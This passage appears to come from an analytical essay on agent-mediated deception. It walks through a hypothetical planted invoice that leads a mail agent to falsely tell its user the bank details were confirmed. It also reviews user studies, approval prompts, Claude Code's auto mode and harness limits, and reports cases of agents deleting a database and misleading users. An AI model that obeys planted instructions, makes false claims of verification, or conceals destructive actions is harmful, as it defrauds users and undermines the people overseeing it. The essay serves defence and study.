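The calculation also assumes that the user has decided how much to check. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed had made that decision. One knowingly skipped checks and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. But another said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly".

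## When a manipulated agent deceives its user

A user who rarely opens their mailbox relies on the mail agent's summaries to decide what to do. An attacker who can influence those summaries may get the user to do something the agent cannot do itself, such as paying a fake invoice.

### From a planted email to a payment

Suppose the user expects a £2,400 bill from a roofing company. An attacker sends a convincing invoice with the attacker's bank details and a line asking any assistant that reads the mailbox to vouch for those details. In this run the agent follows the planted request and writes in its summary for the user: "The roofers have sent their invoice for £2,400. Their bank details have changed, and I have confirmed the new ones." The agent has not confirmed anything, but the user logs in to the bank and pays the attacker.

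The agent only read an email and wrote a summary, as the user had asked. Removing its permission to send mail would have prevented the marmalade message but not this payment. The bank's records would show that the user made the payment. SecureFlag's *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from a security training company, warns that an agent's role in such a loss can be hard to detect later because a human carried out the final, recorded action.

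If the real roofers had emailed their customers a warning about fake invoices, the planted line could also have included an instruction for the agent to leave that warning out of the summary.

The user could still have caught the fraud by phoning the roofers or comparing the bank details with an old invoice. But both checks looked unnecessary because the agent claimed in its summary that it had already done the checking.

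### How this differs from phishing

In phishing, an attacker sends a fraudulent message directly to a person, usually posing as someone the person trusts. Without an agent, the user would receive the fake invoice as a phishing email and see the sender's address, any clumsy wording and the unfamiliar bank details, all signs that security training teaches people to look for. The agent's summary removes most of these signs and restates the attacker's claim in the same style as its accurate reports.

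In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this agent-mediated deception. They argue that the user's state of mind differs too, since someone who gets an unexpected email may wonder whether it is safe, while someone who has given an agent a job mostly wants to know whether it is done. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it, because no group received the same deception by ordinary email.

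An attack through an agent can also fail at an extra step, because it has to manipulate the agent before it can deceive the user. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fake invoice fools 5% of the people who read it themselves, while the planted line works on the agent in 2% of runs and 90% of users then believe the summary. The attack through the agent would succeed only 1.8% of the time. If the planted line worked in 10% of runs, the attack would succeed 9% of the time, more often than ordinary phishing.

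### OWASP's category

OWASP (2025) drew on more than 100 experts to compile a list of the ten most critical security risks for agents. The ninth is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post that launched the list, describes it as "Confident, polished explanations" that misled people into approving harmful actions. The post says the listed risks are not theoretical and names a real or demonstrated case for six of the ten categories, but not for this one.

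The usual examples are hypothetical. In one SecureFlag scenario, a finance assistant reads a poisoned invoice and recommends an urgent payment, which a manager approves without checking the bank details. In another, a coding assistant suggests a "quick fix" that steals source code or installs a back door when the user pastes it into a terminal. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* describes this kind of invoice fraud as already happening in production, but it is a vendor's glossary entry and so is weak evidence of that.

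The category also covers harm without an attacker. In *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents*, the software developer Will Velida applies it to an agent he built to answer questions about his own health data. He worries most that a tool call will fail and the agent will make up a plausible number. A count of incidents in this category could therefore include both attacks and ordinary errors.

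OWASP proposes nine kinds of safeguard. The table applies six to the roofing invoice. Velida quotes five of these, and SecureFlag describes the sixth, which concerns the origin of information.

| Safeguard | What it could mean for the fake invoice |
|---|---|
| Approval in several steps before risky actions | The user confirms the payment and separately confirms the new bank details |
| Tamper-proof logs | A record proves that the agent claimed to have confirmed the details |
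| Monitoring for exposed data and risky actions | The operator notices several users paying the same new account |
| Risk summaries that the model didn't write, and a way to report suspicious behaviour | A fixed message warns that this sender's bank details have changed |
| More oversight for riskier actions, with labels such as "unverified source", and staff training | The summary marks the bank details as unverified |
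| Verifiable information about where each claim came from | The user can see that the "confirmation" came from the invoice email itself |

The fourth safeguard addresses deception most directly, because an attacker who can manipulate the model can also get it to write a reassuring explanation. SecureFlag likewise warns against treating a model's reasons as a guarantee of safety. Approval steps would offer less protection if the user paid through the bank's own website, where the harness has no control.

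Velida also suggests comparing an agent's answers with its tool calls. If his agent answers a question about his data without calling a tool, it probably invented the answer. The mail agent's log would list the new invoice but no older ones among the files it opened, so it had nothing to compare the bank details with. Software would need to understand the claim in the summary to detect this mismatch automatically.

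OWASP recommends these safeguards, but its list doesn't measure how well they work. Li and colleagues tested one of them, warnings to the user, on people working with manipulated agents.

### The HAT-Lab experiment

Li and colleagues built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace in which people use an agent to complete realistic tasks. They recruited 329 people online and excluded 26 for rushing, ignoring instructions or giving poor answers. Of the remaining 303, 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs, and most used AI every day or frequently. Each person did three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes.

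Every task contained a manipulation.

| The user's task | What the manipulated agent did |
|---|---|
| Produce cover letters | Spelled "University" as "Universität" |
| Choose the best job candidate | Exaggerated one candidate's qualifications |
| Produce a medical report | Reported a depression score that was dangerously high |
| Assess a programmer's code | Misjudged the code's quality |
| Answer a question with sources | Stopped searching the web and invented citations |
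| Find a software package | Recommended a malicious package |
| Book a health appointment and a flight | Put private health details in the flight booking |
| Review and answer email | Sent private information to the attacker, then deleted the request and the reply |
| Choose a means of transport | Added $10 to a competitor's fare |

The agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In trials before the study, the manipulations worked on it 98.9% of the time, so nearly every participant would have encountered a manipulated agent. The results therefore concern what people notice after an attack has worked, and can't be used to estimate how often attacks work.

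Each participant received one of three warnings. Some saw a disclaimer once, at the start. Others saw an icon and a short reminder with each of the agent's replies. When the agent produced something suspicious, the rest got an alert that they had to acknowledge before continuing.

The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, and then asked what had seemed wrong. They counted participants as having identified the attack only if they correctly described how it worked.

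### How many people noticed

The warnings that participants saw repeatedly did better than the single disclaimer.

| Warning | Participants | Answers about tasks | Noticed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 183 | 549 | 8.6% |
| Reminder with each reply | 60 | 180 | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 180 | 25.0% |

Correct identification was rarer, at 2.7% with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alerts.

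Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it only matches a share of answers. Each of the 183 people did three tasks, and 47 of the resulting 549 answers is 8.6%, whereas no whole number of people out of 183 gives that percentage. Across all three groups, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack. People were therefore less oblivious than the 8.6% suggests, although they still missed most of the attacks.

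The paper also gives conflicting group sizes. According to its description of the method, the researchers randomly assigned 101, 103 and 99 people to the three warnings, but the results tables list 183, 60 and 60. The published overall rate of 14.1% fits only the sizes in the tables. Random assignment with equal chances would almost never produce such an uneven split, so the description is probably wrong or incomplete. If the researchers recruited some of the disclaimer group separately, differences between the people in each group could explain part of the warnings' apparent effect.

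If the groups were comparable, the improvement from 8.6% to 20% is too large to attribute to chance, even after allowing for each person giving three answers. The rise from 20% to 25% could easily be due to chance. On this measure, the experiment supports replacing a single disclaimer with something more visible, but it gives little reason to prefer alerts to reminders.

### Missing comparison groups

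HAT-Lab had no control group with an unattacked agent, so we can't tell how often people would call a good answer "unusual or questionable", particularly when "unsure" counts. If they did so 5% of the time, more than half of the 8.6% could be false alarms. A warning might also make people suspicious of everything the agent wrote, which would raise the noticing rate even if they got no better at telling attacks from normal work.

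The identification rates partly weaken this objection, because it is hard to describe an attack correctly by luck. Among the answers that counted as noticing, 15 of 47 (32%) also identified the attack when participants saw the disclaimer, compared with 31 of 45 (69%) when they saw the alerts. The alerts therefore seem to have done more than raise general suspicion. But they may also have given participants a large hint, since they appeared at the moment something was wrong. A real product would have to detect that moment itself, and would sometimes interrupt people when nothing was wrong.

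The study also had no group without a warning. This probably matters less, as only 24% of the disclaimer group noticed the disclaimer.

The timing of the questions is unclear. The example questionnaire for the cover-letter task asks whether anything seemed unusual and then reveals the manipulation. If participants filled in a questionnaire like this after each task, the first would have put them on guard for the next two. In the paper's outline of the procedure, the question about anything unusual comes after all three tasks, which would avoid that problem but require participants to remember details from earlier tasks.

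### What noticing measures

The noticing rate is also an imperfect measure of over-trust, because some attacks left little evidence. The mail agent in HAT-Lab deleted both the attacker's request and its own reply, so a participant who checked the mailbox afterwards might have found nothing wrong. To separate over-trust from a lack of evidence, the researchers would need to know how often a careful person with enough time could find each attack.

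A participant could also notice that the job candidate's ranking was odd and choose that candidate anyway, or reject the candidate for an unrelated reason. The reported rates of noticing therefore don't show how many people would have made the harmful choice.

The staged setting could have raised or lowered the rates. People working in their own mailbox would recognise a stranger's name or an unusual request more easily than participants in a simulated one, and they would have more to lose. But they might also have months of good experience with their agent and might check it less than one they had just started using in an experiment.

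Even taken at face value, the effect of the alerts was modest. People missed 91.4% of the attacks with the disclaimer and 75% with the alerts. Switching from the disclaimer to alerts would reduce unnoticed attacks by about 18%, whereas halving the attack success rate would reduce them by 50% if people noticed the same share of attacks.

### When the user can't easily check

The alerts seemed to help much more in some tasks than in others.

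| Task | Noticed with disclaimer | Noticed with alert |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Transport | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. Someone who stops to look can see a misspelled word or follow a citation, but checking whether an email is genuine or a fare is correct takes longer. If the 60 people who got alerts were evenly divided among the three sets of tasks, each figure in the last column comes from about 20 people. The 15% for email would then be three people, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 36%, so the alerts may not have helped with email at all.

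The roofing invoice would be a hard case for the same reason. An alert might make the user pause, but rereading the summary wouldn't reveal that the bank details were false. The user would have to check them against an old invoice or phone the roofers, and an alert that included the number from an old invoice would make that easier.

### Warnings that increased trust

Participants who missed the attacks despite reminders or alerts often said at the end that they trusted AI systems more than before. Li and colleagues think these participants took the warnings as a sign of a well-monitored system. One IT professional wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". In the group with alerts, people who noticed nothing also rated the experience more pleasant than people who noticed an attack (4.59 out of 5, compared with 3.96).

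Some increase in trust would be reasonable if the warnings had protected these people, but the people missed the attacks anyway. Similarly, a user of the mail agent might take a day without alerts as proof that nothing was wrong, when the detector had missed the fake invoice.

This evidence comes from one question about how participants' trust had changed, so it doesn't show that they would check less the next day. Similarly, over 90% of the people who noticed an attack while receiving reminders or alerts said they would be more careful in future, but that doesn't show that they would be. Li and colleagues propose training people with simulated attacks. To find out whether this works, they would have to give the same people another manipulated agent weeks later. Older research found that training didn't prevent automation bias, so this training may not work either.

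### Technical experts

Technical professionals noticed the deception slightly less often than other participants under all three warnings. Their rates were 6.8% versus 9.6% with the disclaimer, 18.4% versus 21.5% with the reminders, and 22.2% versus 26.5% with the alerts. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts focus on the quality of an agent's output and assume the agent worked properly.

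They report no significance test for this comparison. In the disclaimer group, the largest, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance nearly a quarter of the time even if all 549 answers were independent. The other two groups contained only 29 and 21 professionals. The coding and medical tasks went to people with relevant backgrounds, so the professionals may also have faced a different mix of attacks.

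The difference was most striking in the coding tasks. None of the professionals noticed the malicious package, compared with 8.1% of the others, though that percentage may represent only three people out of 37. When assessing a programmer's code, 9.1% of professionals noticed something wrong, compared with 13.5% of the others.

Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed less often than those without one (4.6% compared with 10.7%). The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the test appears to treat each person's three answers as independent. Education is also not the same as technical skill. The results suggest expertise gave little protection, but they don't establish that it made people worse at noticing.

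In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners. Participants in that study knew their job was to get the code right, whereas people in HAT-Lab had another task to finish and no particular reason to suspect the agent. Skill may therefore help mostly when people are already looking for a problem.

### Confidence and suspicion

Before the experiment, about three quarters of participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI. The more confident participants noticed 8.0% of attacks and the less confident 8.9%, which is not a meaningful difference. Developers therefore learn very little by asking users whether they would recognise a manipulated agent.

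People who reported low trust in the agent during a task noticed the attack 23.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% for the rest. Li and colleagues treat low trust as a predictor of noticing, but noticing may instead have lowered trust. The questionnaire asked about trust and about anything unusual at the same time, and someone who had just found invented citations would naturally give a low trust rating.

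The evidence is mixed on whether people's trust before the experiment was related to noticing an attack. One comparison found that people who noticed an attack had started with slightly lower trust than those who didn't (3.68 versus 3.96 out of 5), while another found no relationship.

The study's claim that people recognise risky tasks but don't act on that knowledge is also weaker than it appears. Participants rated the medical manipulation as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. In the example questionnaire, the question about seriousness comes after the manipulation is revealed. If the medical questionnaire followed the same order, the ratings show how serious participants thought the attack was in hindsight, not whether they saw the danger while working.

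### Demonstrations and real incidents

Separate studies have shown that attackers can make agents hide harmful actions and that people often miss what a manipulated agent has done. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, contestants got agents to conceal attacks, but no real users read the agents' closing messages. HAT-Lab tested real people, but its attacks were staged and almost always worked. OpenAI's resignation-letter example was also a test.

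*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide from the security company Cycode, describes three cases from 2025 that are closer to everyday use. In one, a crafted email could extract corporate data through Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list this weakness, called EchoLeak, under a different category, where an attacker hijacks an agent's goal. The attack didn't require anyone to believe a false statement.

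In another case, a real attacker used a hijacked pull request (a proposed change to a program's code) to put instructions to wipe data into Amazon's AI coding extension. The change reached nearly a million developers. The attacker exploited developers' trust in the extension, but the danger came from the destructive instructions, not from a false account of the agent's work.

In the third case, a coding agent deleted a live database while nobody was supposed to change the code, then misled its user about whether the data could be recovered. Cycode's description mentions no attacker. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list what appears to be the same incident, at the software company Replit, under "Rogue Agents". The agents that falsified their transcripts during the Hugging Face attack also misled the people reviewing them, but no outsider had manipulated those agents.

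None of these cases combines an outside attacker, an agent that misled its own user, and a real victim who believed the agent. Attackers may rarely need all three. To steal data, for example, an attacker needs only an agent that sends the data without telling the user.

Victims may also fail to recognise such attacks. The user who paid the fake roofing invoice would probably discover the loss when the real roofers asked for their money. The user would then search the mailbox, find the fraudulent email and report an ordinary case of phishing. Unless someone had kept the agent's summary, nothing would show that the agent had vouched for the bank details.

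## Approval prompts, warnings and limits outside the model

An agent's harness can require the user's approval before the agent sends a message or moves money. It can also block some actions regardless of the model's output. The user who paid the fake roofing invoice never saw an approval prompt, because the agent only read an email and wrote a summary.

### What an approval prompt has to do

An approval prompt can prevent harm only if it appears before the harmful step, it shows what that step will really do, and the user has the knowledge and time to answer it.

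An approval prompt at the end of the morning's work would come too late to stop "marmalade" reaching the garden centre. "Send reply?" would appear in time but leave out the recipient and the text. The harness should fill in both from the actual tool call, because a manipulated agent could describe the message misleadingly. "Pay account 40718823?" is accurate, but few people could answer it without seeing the number from an old invoice for comparison.

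General warnings require even more effort from users, who have to work out what might be wrong. In HAT-Lab, people who got an interrupting alert still missed three-quarters of the attacks.

### How often users approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

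A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Suppose five of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous commands. A perfect reviewer would refuse those five and approve 99.5%. A user who approves 97% refuses 30 prompts, which might include all five dangerous ones or none.

Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A programmer might reject a safe plan because it would take too long.

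Turning prompts off isn't always careless, because someone who watches the work and steps in occasionally may supervise it better than someone who clicks "allow" on 80 prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users grant more autonomy. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt more often when something seems unusual, though The Decoder describes the increase as small.

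To test whether users catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. People who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start, which would explain part of the decline. Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts, but 13.6% is low enough that the prompts would probably look weak even after a generous correction.

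### A second model as the reviewer

The replacement, called auto mode, sends riskier actions to a second model, which blocks those it judges dangerous or unauthorised. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands in the same experiment, or 89%. That figure doesn't measure false alarms, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

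The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the emails and web pages the agent has read. This makes it harder for a manipulated agent to get something approved by arguing for it, and it keeps text planted in those emails and pages away from the second model. However, the second model sometimes can't be used to determine where the agent got a piece of information.

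The check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

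In a separate test by the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections worked against three Claude models running auto mode. Without auto mode, injections succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models themselves had resisted nearly all of them. The 720 attempts were also ten repeats of 72 scenarios, and counting each scenario once gives an upper bound of about 4% on the success rate for new scenarios of the same kind.

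### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Users can also watch an agent while it works. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Dark patterns are designs that push people into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others.

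The participants watched recordings of Operator. They could pause a recording, show approval by letting it play, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions. The paper states that people did better as supervisors in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results table shows higher avoidance in ten, no difference in four and lower avoidance in two.

Some of the improvement probably came from the agent. When the researchers ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five, which were also the ones supervisors avoided least often.

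| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Apparently compulsory registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |

Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so the individual rows are imprecise. Supervision seems to have helped with most of these manipulations, but a request for confirmation often wasn't enough. Participants could also avoid a manipulation by abandoning the task. Tang and colleagues found that participants often did this when the agent behaved unexpectedly, even if they hadn't spotted the dark pattern.

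Supervising an agent narrowed people's attention to whatever it was looking at. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did alone. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. Someone watching a mail agent open the garden centre's newsletter might similarly overlook an urgent message that it had left unopened.

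### Showing the consequence of the whole task

An action can look harmless in an approval prompt because the problem lies several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. When the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor, the recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse.

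The researchers' proposed prompt first repeats the user's restriction word for word. It then shows the exact file and recipient and states the combined effect: the agent built this attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. The user can open the records behind that statement.

Software outside the model keeps these records. Whenever the agent creates a file, the software records every source the agent read to make that file, along with the origins of those sources. It may include a source the agent didn't use, but it won't silently drop a sensitive one. Before a risky action, the software compares the likely effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the records are incomplete, "unknown".

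To test the prompt, the researchers divided 80 volunteers among four designs and asked each person to judge 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
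| Restriction and combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two designs, a log and the new prompt, contained the same facts, but the new prompt organised them around the consequence. After adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the new prompt than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the new prompt may be no better at preventing them. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 with either design.

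Hossain and colleagues also let the software block violations and unknowns without asking anyone. In 120 attacked runs with each of two small models, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. When the researchers removed the user's own restriction and left the check with a general list of sensitive actions, the check found 30 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69, and false alarms tripled.

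### How often to interrupt

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied how often an agent should stop for confirmation. They first watched eight people use existing agents. When a result looked wrong, participants usually searched the agent's steps from the beginning, told it how to fix the first mistake, and waited while it redid everything after that point.

Their model chooses the checkpoints that minimise the total expected time. For each possible next checkpoint, it adds the time to confirm the work to the expected time to find and correct a mistake, redo the affected steps and finish the task. It works backwards from the end of the task, so it has already computed the best schedule for the later steps when it reaches an earlier one.

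Suppose an agent takes ten steps and gets each right 90% of the time, and that one mistake spoils every later step. The chance of at least one mistake by step j is 1 − 0.9^j. Adding these chances over all ten steps gives the average number of spoiled steps, about 4.1. A check after step five would reduce that average to 2.6, and a check after every step would reduce it to one. These figures ignore mistakes in the repeated steps. If each step takes 20 seconds, the halfway check saves about 30 seconds of repeated work. Eight further checks would save only about 33 more seconds in total, so most users would find them a waste of time.

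In an experiment with 48 people and simulated agents, the model's checkpoint schedule cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, compared with a single check at the end. It cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early but added 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the extra checkpoints. However, all the paired comparisons contained a mistake. At the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would contain none, and extra checkpoints would only slow those down.

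The schedule minimises time, so it isn't a security measure by itself. It assumes that the user spots any mistake at a checkpoint and that the agent can redo the work, but the agent can't take back an email it has sent. The schedule also includes fewer checks as the agent gets better at ordinary work, even if it is just as vulnerable to attack. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

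### When a prompt is worth its cost

The results from Hossain and colleagues make it possible to estimate when a prompt is worth showing. The average cost of a request is:

t + (1 − p) × f × r + p × (1 − d) × L

Here t is the time spent deciding, p is the chance that the request is harmful, f is the share of harmless requests the user refuses, r is the time lost to each such refusal, d is the share of harmful requests the user catches, and L is the loss from a harmful request that gets through.

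Suppose the mail agent tries to send a file, a wrong refusal wastes two minutes, and a leak does as much harm as losing 40 hours of work. The table uses the study's catch rates, refusal rates and decision times for the short description and the consequence prompt, and treats the median times as averages.

| Chance that a request is harmful | No prompt | Short description | Consequence prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
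| 1 in 100 | 24 minutes | 13.6 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 0.9 minutes |

At one in 10,000, either prompt wastes more time than it saves. At one in 1,000, the slower prompt is the better choice because it catches more leaks.

Those catch rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because half of the requests in the study were harmful. If the short description caught only 13.6% of leaks, as in Anthropic's experiment, the time lost with one harmful request in 1,000 would be 2.5 minutes, slightly worse than with no prompt. A user who clicked without reading would spend less time on each prompt but get almost no protection.

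Showing the prompt only for riskier requests makes it more worthwhile. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, one in 50 goes to a new address, and all the harmful requests are in that second group. Then one in 200 requests to new addresses is harmful. The consequence prompt would cut the average time lost per request to a new address from 12 minutes to 3.7, and the user would see one-fiftieth as many prompts. Simple software can pick out these requests by comparing each address with a list.

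### Limits in ordinary software

Developers often write security rules into the agent's standing instructions, such as "never email strangers". Pirch and colleagues point out that these rules are only text for the model to interpret, and later text can override them. They compare the model to an untrusted user and the harness to the core of the operating system, which controls what each user may do.

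*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) measures how much a written limit helps. In each of 100 scenarios, an email from a colleague combined a permitted task with a forbidden request to contact an outsider. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in six. When the user stated explicitly that contacting outsiders required their approval, the counts fell to 12, zero and zero. The instruction helped, but even zero failures in 100 scenarios is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

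The harness checks each tool call against its rules after the model has written the call. The mail agent's harness might apply these rules to every message.

| Recipient in saved contacts? | Attachment? | Fewer than 20 messages sent today? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Send after ten minutes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Ask the user |
| No | No | Yes | Ask the user |
| No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
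| Either | Either | No | Refuse |

The rule depends on three yes-or-no facts, so a developer can test all eight combinations in less than a second, and each will give the same result every time. A developer can't test a model this way, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible texts of just 100 tokens, and the model may respond to the same text differently on different runs.

The marmalade message would go to an address outside the user's contacts, so the harness would prompt the user for approval before sending it. This guarantee covers only the decision table, so the developer also has to check that the software identifies every recipient correctly and that all outgoing mail passes through the rule.

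Other limits reduce the damage when an attack works. An agent that only summarises mail doesn't need permission to send it. If an agent can spend at most £50 a day and the user reviews the account every 30 days, an attacker can take at most £1,500 between reviews. Isolation limits what an agent can reach. For example, a coding agent can run on a separate machine with no access to the user's passwords. Delay and undo give people time to notice a mistake. The ten-minute wait would let the user cancel a bad reply if they noticed it in time. Claude Code can edit files inside a project without a separate check partly because programmers can review those edits through version control, which keeps the earlier versions.

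### What fixed rules miss and what they cost

These rules, like the recipient check used in testing, would let through the resignation letter in OpenAI's example unless the user spotted it during the ten-minute wait. They would not apply to the fake roofing invoice, which involves no outgoing message.

Software can help users catch some misleading summaries. The harness could print the sender and subject of every unread email below the agent's summary, so the user could see if the agent had left one out. But verifying a statement such as "I have confirmed the new bank details" would require a separate check.

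Strict rules also make an agent less useful. If the mail agent can't reply to strangers without permission, it will keep interrupting someone whose job is answering new customers. When Hossain and colleagues' software had incomplete records, it blocked every action it couldn't evaluate, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell more sharply, to 76.7%.

A wrong rule fails consistently. If the contact list automatically included every sender, for example, the rule would let "marmalade" through every time. Users also loosen rules for convenience. According to Anthropic, 5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed programs that could run almost any code. Auto mode now suspends such broad permissions.

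In tests of four popular agents, Pirch and colleagues found that several built-in protections failed in practice and that safe use took detailed knowledge and careful configuration. Safe defaults therefore help most people more than a long page of settings. All four agents also enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that handled incoming text, whereas an operating system would separate the two.

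### The argument that prompt injection can't be eliminated

Many defences try to separate instructions from data, so that an agent obeys its user and treats an email only as information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this isn't enough, because whether an action is right often depends on facts in the email. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and add that the head of department has approved it. If that is true, the agent should act on it. An agent that ignored every such statement couldn't be fooled by a false claim of approval, but it would be useless for processing refunds.

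The proof concerns two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the department head approved the refund, and in the other, an attacker invented the approval. Because the agent has the same information in both, it pays with the same probability, p. It pays the attacker with probability p and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. The same limit applies to a better model if it still has no way to tell the situations apart.

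The researchers also tested two detection tools, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 8,400 emails in matched pairs. The emails in each pair were almost identical, but one falsely claimed that the user or an organisation's policy had already authorised the assistant to act. The tools scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two kinds of email apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

This was a hard test because the tools were given only the email and not the user's request, so nobody could be sure whether the user had given permission. The result is good evidence that a filter for suspicious wording will miss false claims in ordinary business language, but it doesn't show that every detector would fail. A check that compares the agent's actions with the user's request, as auto mode does, has more information to work with.

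A version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist prompt injection did worse than the original on emails with false claims. When the user had asked only for a summary, the trained version sent an unauthorised reply to 88.2% of these emails, compared with 54.0% for the original. On a separate set of 4,300 cruder attacks, neither version sent anything, but the trained one flagged only 54.6% as suspicious, compared with 89.8% for the original. The researchers suggest that the training had prepared the model for a simpler kind of attack. They tested only two versions of one model, so other training methods might do better.

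The strongest objection to the proof is that it applies only when the two situations are indistinguishable. If the harness can look up the approval in the finance system, it can tell a real approval from an invented one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, and acknowledge that they haven't proved that every agent will face indistinguishable situations. They expect the problem to grow as agents become more autonomous, because attackers can invent an endless variety of claims and each method of verification covers only some of them. That prediction depends on how much people let future agents do without verification.

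The proof also treats both errors as fixed events and doesn't measure the harm they do. A developer might let an agent pay unverified refunds of up to £20 and require a record of approval for anything larger. Some attackers would still get £20, but the loss would be small and honest claimants would seldom have to wait. For the roofing invoice, the software could compare the account number with the one on last year's invoice and hold the payment if they differed. The planted line might still fool the model, but the user would see both numbers before paying.
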